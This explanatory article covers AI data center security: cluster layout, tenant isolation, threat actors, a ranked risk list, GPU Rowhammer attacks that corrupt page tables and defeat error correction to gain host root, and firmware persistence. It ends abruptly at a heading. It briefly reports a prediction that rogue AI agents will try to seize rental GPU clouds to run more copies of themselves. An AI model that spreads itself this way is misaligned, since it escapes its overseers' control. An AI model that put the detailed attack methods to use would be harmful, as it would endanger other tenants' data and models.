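# Security of AI data centers: hardware integrity, tenant isolation, network fabrics, supply chain and patching

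## What distinguishes an AI data center from a traditional one

An AI data center is a facility where companies train artificial-intelligence models and run them for users. It has the racks, cabling, power supply and cooling of any data center, but it differs in its accelerators, which are chips built for parallel arithmetic. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and they do the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all of a model's work. Developers of the most capable models use clusters of hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Many operators rent out their accelerators. A tenant is a customer whose work runs on infrastructure shared with other customers, and a neocloud is a cloud provider whose main business is renting out GPUs.

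Security in an AI data center means protecting the machines, and the models and data on them, from theft, spying, sabotage and unauthorized use. Much of it is ordinary computer security. The rest follows from how engineers build a cluster and who gets to use it.

### The parts of a cluster

The basic unit is the node, a single server that typically has several accelerators (eight is common) and one or two ordinary processors. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the accelerator's package. Because HBM is so close to the accelerator, it can have many more parallel channels than ordinary server memory, which sits in separate modules elsewhere on the board. The accelerator needs these channels because it repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up almost all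 of a finished model.

Two fabrics, or high-speed networks, connect the accelerators. The scale-up fabric, such as Nvidia's NVLink, links accelerators within a node or a rack. The scale-out fabric, usually InfiniBand or a specially tuned form of Ethernet, links nodes in different racks. A separate management network connects the operator's staff to the baseboard management controller (BMC) on each server, a small computer that lets them control the server remotely, even when it is off. They can also use the BMC to replace firmware, which is software stored on a device that runs below the operating system and remains when the operating system is reinstalled.

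A diagram in a customer datasheet from Lambda (2025), a company that rents out GPU clusters, shows InfiniBand switches, Ethernet switches, management switches, a storage cluster and a few "head nodes". People control all the other servers from the head nodes, which commonly run the scheduler, a program that assigns waiting jobs to free nodes.

Security specialists need to know which of these parts can reach which. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) sorts them into four zones. It is the first public draft of Special Publication 800-239 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and is open for comment until September 25, 2026. The computing zone contains the nodes and both fabrics. The data storage zone holds training data, finished models and intermediate copies. The access zone is where users and administrators log in,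 outside data arrives, and customers' questions to a running model come in through a server called an AI gateway. The management zone contains the scheduler, the identity records, the monitoring systems and the operators' end of the BMC network.

The borders between zones are the natural places for security checks. A tenant's code should run in the computing zone, and a tenant who gets from there into the management zone may gain control of every node in the cluster.

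### One training job

Suppose a company wants to train a language model on 1,024 accelerators, or 128 nodes of eight. Its engineers copy text and code into the storage zone through data transfer nodes in the access zone, then log in and submit a job. The scheduler reserves 128 free nodes and starts the same program on each, and every accelerator loads its part of the model into HBM. A large model has to be split up this way. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes, several times the memory of one accelerator.

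Training then repeats one cycle many thousands of times. Each accelerator runs a different batch of data through the model, measures the error, and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives for each weight how steeply the error rises (or falls, if the number is negative) when that weight increases slightly. The accelerators then pool their gradients in an operation called all-reduce. If accelerator *i* has computed the gradient g_i and there are N accelerators, each of them finishes the operation with the same average:

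g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

Each accelerator subtracts a small multiple of g from its copy of the weights, which should reduce the error, and the next cycle begins. (Where the model is in parts, the averaging runs among the accelerators that hold the same part, and the parts also pass intermediate results to one another.)

No accelerator can finish the average before the last contribution arrives, so one slow chip slows all 1,024, and a node that drops out leaves the other 127 waiting. Because the cluster behaves as a single machine in this way, ordinary failure rates become disruptive. If each server breaks down once in five years (43,800 hours) on average, a cluster of 128 servers has a breakdown about every two weeks, and a cluster of 10,000 has one about every four and a half hours. These figures are only illustrative, but they agree with the experience of Guo and Tomlinson, who describe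 daily and sometimes hourly hardware failures and say that a single node's failure can halt a run of several weeks.

Engineers limit the damage with checkpoints, complete copies of the weights that the program periodically writes to storage. After a failure, the scheduler supplies a replacement node and the run restarts from the last checkpoint, so only the work since then is lost. Some newer systems recompute only the part of the step that the failed node was working on. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* includes the claim that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training. That seems too strong for a single clean outage if the checkpoints are good, but it is more plausible for recurring outages or damage that nobody notices.

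Unnoticed errors are harder to deal with than delays, and they spread between nodes in the same way. Some defective chips pass factory tests but later return incorrect results without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. During training, one such result is averaged with those from other nodes, which corrupts every copy of the weights, and the next checkpoint saves the corrupted weights. Guo and Tomlinson discuss this as a manufacturing problem, but an attacker who could cause such errors deliberately on one node would also corrupt every copy.

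### Enterprise servers and scientific supercomputers

An enterprise data center runs e-mail, databases and websites on servers that depend little on one another. When one fails, software moves its work elsewhere and few people notice. Most users are the company's own staff, or customers who see a web page but never run their own code on the server.

An AI data center is more like a scientific supercomputer, which also runs one calculation across thousands of nodes on fast networks. NIST first drew the four zones for supercomputers. Some of the differences that Guo and Tomlinson list are technical. AI accelerators save memory and time by using less precise numbers (8 or 16 bits) than simulations do (32 or 64). Training data sits largely in object storage, a simple system that stores and returns whole items and handles very large quantities well. Besides Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers,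 operators increasingly use Kubernetes, a system from cloud computing that places and restarts programs across many machines.

For security, the difference in the access zone matters more. A supercomputer center typically serves researchers whose projects it has approved. An AI data center may answer questions from the general public, retrieve outside documents while doing so, and rent raw capacity to any company that pays, so its operator has to deal with more users it doesn't know and log more kinds of traffic.

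Most traffic in an AI data center comes from all-reduce operations and the exchange of intermediate results between accelerators, and it never reaches the access zone. It far exceeds the traffic entering or leaving the building, and perimeter firewalls do not inspect it. The fabrics that carry it also have few means of inspection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the absence of inspection and enforcement points inside these fabrics among the gaps in existing standards. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system, so it also bypasses monitoring software that runs there.

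Sometimes the network fabric extends beyond a single data center. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft joins data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that several sites can train one model. These links give an attacker another place to intercept or alter traffic.

Nvidia sells most of the accelerators that clouds rent out, so a flaw in its drivers or firmware can be present in a large share of the world's clusters at once. AI data centers are also being built quickly. US companies that operate them spent 40% more on physical assets in 2024 than in 2022, by IAPS's count. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists announcements from early 2025, including Project Stargate's $500 billion pledge, and names security alongside energy as a barrier to growth. Neoclouds have grown quickly too. CoreWeave, one of the largest, reported $2.58 billion in revenue for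 the second quarter of 2026, about 110% more than a year before, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk*. Building in a hurry can leave lasting weaknesses because, as IAPS points out, security features are cheaper to include during design than to add afterwards, and some are impossible to add later.

### Containers, virtual machines and bare metal

How much separates two customers depends on what they rent.

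A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Containers are the usual way to ship AI software because they start quickly and add little overhead. Their weakness is that a tenant who finds a flaw in the shared kernel, or in other software the containers share with the host, may break out and reach the host and its other containers.

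A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An attacker who controls the VM's kernel must still defeat the hypervisor to reach anything outside the VM, and a hypervisor usually has fewer functions to attack than a full kernel.

In a bare-metal rental, the tenant controls a whole physical server, usually with administrator rights. Tenants like getting the hardware's full performance, and no other customer's programs run on the server. But the operator has no software of its own running beneath the customer's, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that such full access makes attacks on the server's boot firmware feasible. At the end of the rental, the operator wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system before assigning the server to the next customer, but malicious code in the firmware would survive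 both steps.

In practice providers combine these forms. A Kubernetes cluster, for example, runs containers on machines that may be virtual or physical. *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests GPU clouds as a customer, comes with a tool that checks Slurm clusters, Kubernetes clusters, standalone VMs, bare-metal machines and containers for outdated software. Lambda sells its large clusters in three versions, from bare metal that the customer manages to Kubernetes that Lambda runs, and promises dedicated computing, network and storage hardware in each. If Lambda keeps this promise, no other tenant is on the cluster during the lease, but earlier tenants may have used the same nodes.

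A provider may also split a single accelerator among several tenants, which raises utilization and puts the tenants closer together than any of the arrangements above.

The users, model owner and operator of an AI data center have to trust one another, a problem Guo and Tomlinson call a "Trust Dilemma". Users want to keep their data private from the operator and the model's owner. The model's owner wants nobody else to copy or alter the weights. The operator has to accept code that it did not write, from people it may not know, and protect its other customers from that code.

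### What attackers want, and who they are

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft. They can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief can use a stolen copy immediately. IAPS notes that their size helps defenders, because weights are too large to memorize or pass on in conversation and are hard to smuggle out unnoticed. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but six months over a covert channel of one megabit per second. Some high-security facilities therefore cap the rate at which data can leave.

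The cap does not protect against distillation, in which someone sends a model many ordinary queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. It also does not protect algorithmic secrets, the methods a developer uses to train its models. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker notes that such a secret may be only a few lines of code, and that a thief who has it can also plan better-informed sabotage.

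Training data is costly to collect and may contain legally protected medical or personal records. Computing time is also worth stealing. Criminals have long used hacked cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and the security company TrendAI forecasts that theft of AI inference (running models to get answers) could overtake illicit mining in 2027. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that the forecast rests on early signs of abuse on honeypots, decoy systems that researchers set up to attract attackers. This is thin evidence for a ranking, and it comes from a company that sells protection.

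Some attackers want to cause damage rather than steal, and might stop a rival's training run or alter a model that an army or a power company relies on.

IAPS expects the most capable attackers to be states, especially China and Russia, and judges that the data centers now being built are not on track to withstand them. It drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, and notes that Chinese state groups have stayed undetected inside critical US networks for months or years. Its argument is based on the attackers' capability and motive. IAPS also cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company believed was the work of an individual with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI did not notify the authorities. Most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that few have occurred. For the most sensitive uses, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference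 Data Centers* proposes facilities stripped down to a few purpose-built functions, and accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as tradeoffs.

Employees and contractors already have access, so they don't need to break in. A malicious tenant has less access than they do but can get it legally, with a credit card or a contract. Guo and Tomlinson would also count AI agents as insiders, which are programs that act on their own over many steps with the permissions of whoever runs them. Asianet Newsable reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity" and predicted that rogue agents would try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. His post cites no case of an agent having done so.

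### The FORGE list

In July 2026 Lava Labs published *The Top 10 Data Center and AI Infrastructure Security Risks*, which ranks the risks from most to least severe, under the label FORGE. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarizes the ranking.

| FORGE | Risk | What AI changes, as SecurityWeek reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Compromise of firmware or hardware | Dense GPU clusters need complex firmware |
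| 02 | Weak networks and interconnects | Fast fabrics often lack encryption and monitoring, and carry high privileges |
| 03 | Poor isolation of tenants, unsafe reuse of machines | Unrelated customers use the same nodes, often one after another |
| 04 | Insecure remote-management network | Automation through BMCs concentrates power |
| 05 | Supply-chain compromise | Scarce GPUs push builders toward less suitable processors |
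| 06 | Insecure building and facility systems | Accelerators tolerate heat badly, and a failure reaches further |
| 07 | Careless handling of data and artifacts, such as model files | The workloads are worth more |
| 08 | Gaps in certification, opaque providers | Same changes as for 03 and 07: unrelated tenants, valuable workloads, reassigned nodes |
| 09 | Insecure operational services | Orchestration software concentrates power |
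| 10 | Vendor embargoes and slow patching | Firmware is complex and hardware scarce |

(An embargo is the period in which a vendor and selected parties know of a vulnerability and the public does not.)

Lava Labs ranks the first five highest because it considers them hard to detect, able to affect a whole cluster, and active below the operating system. That description fits firmware well but tenant isolation less well, since a container breakout often goes through the operating system's kernel. SecurityWeek's account gives no incident counts to support the ranking, so the ranking is best read as the judgment of practitioners. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, has its own Top 10 for neoclouds and AI data centers.

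Lava Labs claims more broadly that these risks are largely familiar from older data centers, but that AI makes them easier to exploit and spreads the damage further. The training job above supports the claim about damage, since one node can halt or corrupt the work of thousands. Exploitation is easier partly because a stranger can now rent a machine with administrator rights that only staff could once have accessed. Guo and Tomlinson agree that many supercomputer threats carry over, but they count some threats as new. Several of their examples, such as distillation and malicious prompts, come in through the AI gateway as ordinary requests. The FORGE titles include no risks of this kind, but they do cover power and cooling systems, which NIST has left to a separate project.

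## Deliberate bit flips in GPU memory

During training, a wrong number on one node can spread to every copy of a model's weights. Defective chips produce such errors by accident, but an attacker can also cause them with Rowhammer, in which a program reads its own memory so intensively that bits change in memory it has no permission to write. Researchers have studied the effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto showed that it also works against Nvidia GPUs, and four further attacks followed within about a year. All four can give an unprivileged GPU program control of the whole server, though under different conditions.

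### How one row disturbs its neighbors

GPUs keep their working data in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows, and tens of thousands of rows form a bank. To read any data, the chip has to activate the whole row containing it, which copies the row into a buffer shared by the entire bank. It has to close that row before it can read another in the same bank. Capacitors leak, so the memory controller refreshes every row before the charge fades. It does this at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the type of graphics memory on every GPU these attacks have succeeded against.

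Each activation slightly disturbs the adjacent rows and makes them leak charge faster. Refreshes normally restore the charge in time, but if a program activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes, some cells in the adjacent rows lose enough charge to read as the opposite value. Those rows may belong to someone else. Permission checks don't prevent this because the program accesses only its own addresses, and the checks don't consider which rows are physically adjacent.

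Newer memory needs fewer row activations to flip a bit. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues give the number before the first flip as about 139,000 for DDR3, an old type of server memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for the low-power LPDDR4. On GDDR6, they measured around 13,000 when hammering the row on one side of the victim row and 8,500 when hammering the rows on both sides.

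Memory makers have added a defense called target row refresh (TRR), in which the chip tracks rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbors early. The tracker is small, with about 16 entries in GDDR6 by the Toronto team's estimate, so attackers mix the rows that do the damage (aggressors) with enough decoy rows to fill the tracker.

### GPUHammer

GPUs looked like poor targets for three reasons. Nvidia does not disclose which addresses share a bank, and even an administrator cannot look it up. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, four to five times as long as on a CPU, so a simple loop cannot activate rows often enough before the next refresh. Nobody had published how the tracker in GDDR6 worked.

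Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, got around each of these obstacles. They recovered the memory layout from timing alone, since two consecutive reads take measurably longer when they go to different rows of the same bank, because the chip has to close one row and open the other. They then hammered with many threads in parallel, reaching nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period, five times what the simple loop achieved. Divided among 24 rows, that is about 20,000 each, which is above the threshold. Short delays kept the threads in step with the refresh commands, so that the decoys filled the tracker every time.

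The attack produced eight bit flips across four banks of one RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 that clouds also rent out. A single flip can make a neural network fail. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 65,536, so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,554 and far outweighs whatever the network adds to it. In five image-recognition models, such flips cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. On the project's website, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report a worst case in which a single flip cut accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among a thousand categories.

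The attack required error correction to be off, the attacker and victim to share the GPU, and the victim's weights to land on a weak memory cell. The attacker looks for weak cells in its own memory, then tries to steer the victim's data onto them. An owner would soon notice a model whose answers had become little better than guesses, so the attack in this form is a kind of vandalism.

### From damaged data to control of the machine

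Three papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026 described attacks that flip bits in the GPU's page tables. Each program on a GPU has its own virtual addresses, which the GPU uses these tables to translate into physical memory locations. The Nvidia driver writes the tables, which are stored in the GPU's memory, and a program cannot normally write to its own. An entry in a page table contains a frame number, which is the physical location of a block of memory, and a two-bit "aperture" field, which determines whether that location is on the GPU or in the main memory of the host server.

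Suppose the attacker has found a weak cell and has induced the driver to put one of the attacker's own page tables on top of it, so that the cell stores one bit of the frame number in a page table entry. The entry points to frame x, and the weak cell holds a 0 in the bit worth 2^k. Hammering turns that bit into a 1, so the entry now points to frame x + 2^k, where the attacker has arranged for another of its page tables to be. One of the attacker's ordinary addresses now leads to this second table, so the attacker can rewrite the table by writing to that address. The attacker can then point other addresses at any frame on the GPU and read or change its contents, including other customers' data.

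Most of the work is getting the page tables into place. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that the driver puts page tables in 2 MB regions, and that the first region lies far from user data. The driver takes a new region from the common pool only when the existing one is full. Filling a region by ordinary allocation would use about 256 GB, far more than the card has. The team reduced this to 1 GB by forcing the driver to use smaller blocks of memory, and used a delay to tell when the driver had created a new region.

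Hu and colleagues filled the space differently, by mapping many virtual addresses to a single frame, which creates many table entries and very little data. With the weak cells already known, their GDDRHammer attack reached host memory in 63.2 seconds on average over 100 trials. In their proof of concept, the victim process printed the address of its secret so that the researchers could verify the result, but a real attacker would have to search for that address. Only 9.2% of the flips they found were in usable positions, so they put much effort into producing more flips.

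*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, describes an attack on the page directory, which is one level above the page tables and holds their locations. A flipped bit in a directory entry sends the GPU to a fake page table that the attacker has written.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used their control of GPU memory for three attacks. They stole secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library during a key exchange. They altered a single branch instruction in Nvidia's matrix library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero without changing the weights, so checking the weights for tampering would not reveal the attack. They also showed that an attacker could read a language model's weights from GPU memory. For the third attack, they moved from the GPU to the host.

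### The IOMMU

The simplest way to reach the host from the GPU is to change the aperture field so that an address refers to host memory, which the GPU can then read and write directly. The host's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits which host memory a device may access, blocks this attack if it is on. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), BIOS settings leave it off by default.

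GPUBreach takes over the host even with the IOMMU on, whereas GDDRHammer and GeForge did so with it off. The IOMMU has to let the GPU access the host memory it uses to exchange messages with the driver. GPUBreach writes false values into the shared structures there. The driver, which runs in the host's kernel, trusts these values and itself writes outside the memory it should be using. This gives the attacker a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights.

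Press reports are unreliable on whether these attacks need the IOMMU disabled. Tom's Hardware wrote that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", but GeForge requires it to be disabled. The Hacker News (2026) attributes this requirement to GeForge "in particular" and contrasts GeForge with GDDRHammer, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in its review of earlier attacks, gives the requirement for both. Even when enabled, the IOMMU protects only the host. It does not stop an attacker who has corrupted the page tables from reading the rest of the GPU's memory, where the weights and other tenants' data are.

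Secondary sources also disagree about which paper reported 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 (a desktop card) and 202 on an A6000. The first count belongs to GeForge. Wan and colleagues' conference slides report over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, whereas Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, but no 3060. The second count very probably belongs to GeForge too, though the evidence is less direct. Hu and colleagues counted 379 flips in four banks of their main A6000, and Tom's Hardware attributes both 1,171 and 202 to GeForge.

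### Error correction by hand

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind can use them to correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two.

A small version protects four data bits with four check bits. Number the eight positions 1 to 8, and put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The check bits go in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each one makes the number of 1s in its group even:

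- Group A, worth 1: positions 1, 3, 5, 7
- Group B, worth 2: positions 2, 3, 6, 7
- Group C, worth 4: positions 4, 5, 6, 7
- Overall group: all eight positions

For the data 1011, group A has two 1s (positions 3 and 7), so position 1 gets a 0. Group B has three, so position 2 gets a 1. Group C has two, so position 4 gets a 0. The first seven positions now hold four 1s, so position 8 gets a 0, and the memory stores 0110 0110.

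If one bit flips, each group that contains it ends up with an odd number of 1s, and the values of those groups add up to the bit's position. For example, position 6 is in groups B and C, which have values 2 and 4. The table shows what happens as more bits flip.

| Flipped positions | Word in memory | Odd groups among A, B, C | Overall count of 1s | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110 0110 | None | Even | Returns 1011 |
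| 6 | 0110 0010 | B and C: 2 + 4 = 6 | Odd | Flips position 6 back, returns 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 0100 0010 | A and C: 1 + 4 = 5 | Even | Reports an error it cannot correct |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 0100 0000 | B: 2 | Odd | "Repairs" position 2, returns 0000 |

Two flips leave the overall count even but make some of the groups odd. No single flip can do that, so the memory does not attempt a repair, which would have changed the correct bit in position 5. Three flips look exactly like a single flip in position 2. The memory flips that correct bit, which makes all the checks pass, then logs a corrected error and returns 0000 where the program had stored 1011.

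Nvidia has not published the error-correcting code its GPUs use. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they could provoke that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data.

### GPUThor

ECC protected well against the first four attacks because they caused so few bit flips that two rarely fell in the same 16 bytes. GPUThor, the Toronto team's August 2026 attack, causes far more flips.

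The earlier attacks mostly gave aggressors and decoys equal numbers of activations, so they spent most of their time on decoys. Hammering the aggressors harder works on CPUs, but GPUs merge repeated reads of the same row from the same group of threads, so the extra reads don't cause extra activations. Wan and colleagues describe GeForge's pattern as favoring the aggressors, but the Toronto team suspects that the GPU merged most of the extra reads, because GeForge's flip rate on the A6000 is about the same as GPUHammer's. GPUs don't merge reads from different thread groups to different parts of the row. The team also found that the defense in GDDR6 seems to act only about once every 72 refresh intervals, each under two microseconds long. GPUThor therefore hammers the aggressors for five intervals and spends the sixth on decoys alone. An aggressor gets up to 110,000 activations per refresh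 period, 6.6 times as many as before.

With ECC off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards of the Ampere generation, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The highest published figure for a CPU attack on DDR4 is 550,000. The GPUThor paper's claim of up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier work compares GPUThor on the A5000, the most vulnerable card, with GPUHammer's published result for an A6000. When the team ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips as GPUHammer. This comparison is fairer because cards vary a lot. Hu and colleagues got between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte from different A6000s with the same method.

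Attacks therefore take less time. Finding a weak cell and taking control took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer's pattern. With GPUThor, it took about a minute on each of the four cards, with the IOMMU on and ECC off.

#### With ECC switched on

The GPUThor paper reports an experiment in which the attack gained control of the host with ECC on, but for only one card. It does not support two other accounts of the attack. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, with ECC on, the attack gained root on the host on all four cards. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), a post on the site of the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective" and this kind of attack "largely theoretical".

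That card was the A6000, the only one the team had in its own lab. The other three were in a cloud that did not let customers turn ECC on. In four banks of the A6000, hammering produced 94 double flips that ECC detected and one triple flip that it "repaired" to a wrong value, as in the last row of the table above. The GPU reported a corrected error and kept running. The team placed a page table on those cells and gained root on the host with ECC and the IOMMU on.

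Double flips can also be enough for an attack. The GPU stops about ten milliseconds after an error it cannot correct, and until then the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted page table. Overwriting the record of the attacker's privileges in host memory took less than one millisecond. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in suitable places. But this version worked only with the IOMMU off, and the team assumed that the attacker already knew the record's address from some other leak.

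Preparation took about four days, mostly spent searching for cells that flip together undetected, and the attack itself took under two minutes. The result with both ECC and the IOMMU on depends on a single triple flip, and every result with ECC on comes from a single card. With ECC off, the team found double flips on all three cloud cards and two triple flips on the A5000, so the same methods may well work there too, but nobody has carried out the attack on those cards with ECC on.

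Crashing the GPU is much easier. The A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made it unusable until it was reset. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, as an earlier study of a GPU cluster found, a sustained attack would make the node unavailable nearly 23% of the time. The attack can also do lasting damage. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. At the ninth error, after less than 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 marked itself as eligible for replacement under Nvidia's warranty rules.

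| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | What it corrupts | Control of the host | Did ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Model weights | Not attempted | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Page directory | Only with IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Page tables | With IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Page tables | Only with IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Page tables | With IOMMU on | No, on the one card tested |

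Lin and colleagues collected the flip rates for the earlier attacks from the original papers, so they come from different A6000s.

### Which memory has resisted

The broken cards are all GDDR6 workstation or desktop models. Hu and colleagues got flips on 16 of their 17 A6000s and on none of the eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, which are a generation newer. The Toronto team ran GPUThor on a gigabyte of memory in each of several other cloud GPUs and saw no flips on any of them:

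- **HBM:** one model, the A30, which has HBM2.
- **GDDR6X:** one model, the RTX 4090. Hu and colleagues also label the memory of their eight Ada cards GDDR6X, but the Toronto team counts the Ada workstation cards as newer GDDR6.
- **GDDR6:** the L4, the L40 and the Ada workstation cards, and also the A10 and the mobile RTX 3080. The last two are Ampere cards, so not even every GDDR6 card of that generation is known to be vulnerable.

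There is less evidence on GDDR7. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested GDDR7 cards and could not compromise them, but it does not say how many they tested. Neither Hu and colleagues nor the Toronto team tested any.

The result for HBM matters most to AI data centers because the accelerators that train large models use it. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint site for GDDRHammer and GeForge, says that Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-center accelerators have error correction inside the memory chips that probably hides single flips. That would make HBM harder to attack but not immune. Earlier tests with special laboratory equipment flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations, not far from the figure for GDDR6. GPUBreach also notes that Nvidia's security notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include its main data-center accelerators, among those that may be affected.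 So far no one has published a working attack on HBM from a program running on a GPU. However, only one HBM model has resisted GPUThor, which uses a pattern designed for GDDR6.

### What operators can do, and who is most exposed

Nvidia published a new security notice on August 21, 2026, a few days before the GPUThor paper came out. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, Nvidia recommends turning on ECC and the IOMMU, watching the error counters and restricting untrusted workloads.

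ECC is still worth having. On the A6000, it lengthened an attack from a minute to four days, and if the IOMMU is also on, the attacker needs a rare triple flip as well. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, which is 3 GB on an A6000, and slows programs by up to 10%, so some providers leave it off. GPUBreach found two clouds that rent out A6000s or A4000s with ECC off by default, and customers of the cloud tested in GPUThor could not turn it on.

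Lasting fixes would have to come from manufacturers, and none currently protects the A6000. The driver could keep page tables physically apart from memory that users control. Stronger error-correcting codes can correct several flips, but they use more memory and reduce speed. Newer memory standards let the chip count the activations of every row instead of sampling a few.

GPUs shared by several customers are the most exposed, whether the customers take turns or run at the same time. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, which comes with the ability to run GPU code. The victim's weights and keys pass through the same memory, and an attacker who takes control of the host can also reach every other customer on the server. Customers who rent a whole bare-metal server already have root on it, so these attacks gain them little beyond the ability to wear out the provider's hardware. A company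 that uses its own GPUs faces an intermediate risk, because no outsiders share the machine but any compromised program that can use the GPU may be able to take over the server.

### Telling an attack from a broken chip

GPUs can also produce errors without an attack. Defective chips sometimes return wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. ECC does not catch this if the fault is in the arithmetic circuits, because the memory computes its check bits from a number that is already wrong. An operator can find such a fault by repeating a calculation on a second chip and comparing the answers, but repeating every calculation would double the computation.

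A triple flip, like a defective chip, gives the user a wrong value and no alarm. In the GPUThor tests with ECC on, only one of 95 multi-bit errors went undetected in this way. The others raised an alarm, and most attacks would probably cause many visible errors before they succeeded. But failing hardware causes the same symptoms. Counts of corrected errors rise, the GPU retires rows and crashes, and it eventually marks itself as defective. In a large cluster, where hardware breaks down every day, staff would naturally reset the card or return it to Nvidia, and might never ask which customer had been using it.

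Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. They also found that a triple flip does not cause the GPU to retire a row. Attackers can use the time taken by error corrections to find weak cells while ECC is on, as the team did. A GPU program takes longer to finish if the memory has repaired an error during its run (7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 in the tests), because the GPU has to pass the new count to the driver.

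Scheduler records should help operators distinguish hammering from a hardware defect, because a defect stays with the card while hammering occurs wherever the attacker's jobs run. If several healthy GDDR6 cards develop memory errors one after another, and the same tenant was using each of them at the time, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. To make this comparison, an operator must keep the error logs after a reset and store them where it can match them with the scheduler's records.

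## Firmware and management controllers

A bare-metal tenant already has the control over the host server that the most serious Rowhammer attacks gain. The tenant can try to alter the server's firmware, where a change would survive the disk wipe between rentals.

### The small computers inside a server

Besides its main processors, a GPU server contains several smaller computers that run programs of their own.

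| Part | What its firmware does |
|---|---|
| UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface, the successor to the BIOS) | Starts the hardware and loads the operating system |
| BMC | Lets staff control the server remotely |
| GPU | Sets up the chip and manages its memory and power |
| Network card | Sends and receives traffic, including direct memory access between servers |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | Does a network card's work and runs its own operating system, which often enforces the separation between tenants |
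| Storage controller | Decides where data goes on the drives |

Reinstalling the operating system does not remove a compromise of the BMC or UEFI firmware, both of which start before the operating system does. The BMC runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if it is switched off. When the server is turned on, UEFI runs from a flash chip on the motherboard, sets up the memory and other hardware, and then loads the operating system from disk. Reinstallation changes only the disk, so altered firmware remains and can tamper with the new operating system as it loads.

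UEFI attacks survive a change of hard drive if their code is in the flash chip. Guo and Tomlinson make this claim about UEFI attacks generally, but their draft also notes that some put their code in the EFI system partition, a small area of the disk that holds the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system). Replacing the disk or wiping it completely removes that code, but an installer that reformats only the main partition may miss it.

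According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the firmware security company's researchers used rented machines in 2019 to show that an attacker could put malicious BMC firmware on a bare-metal cloud server and that the firmware would persist when the server went to other customers.

Nvidia signs the firmware of its data-center GPUs. Since the H100, these GPUs can also produce a signed report of the firmware they are running, which a customer can compare with values that Nvidia publishes. A match proves that the firmware came from Nvidia, but the firmware may still have flaws.

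### What a BMC can do

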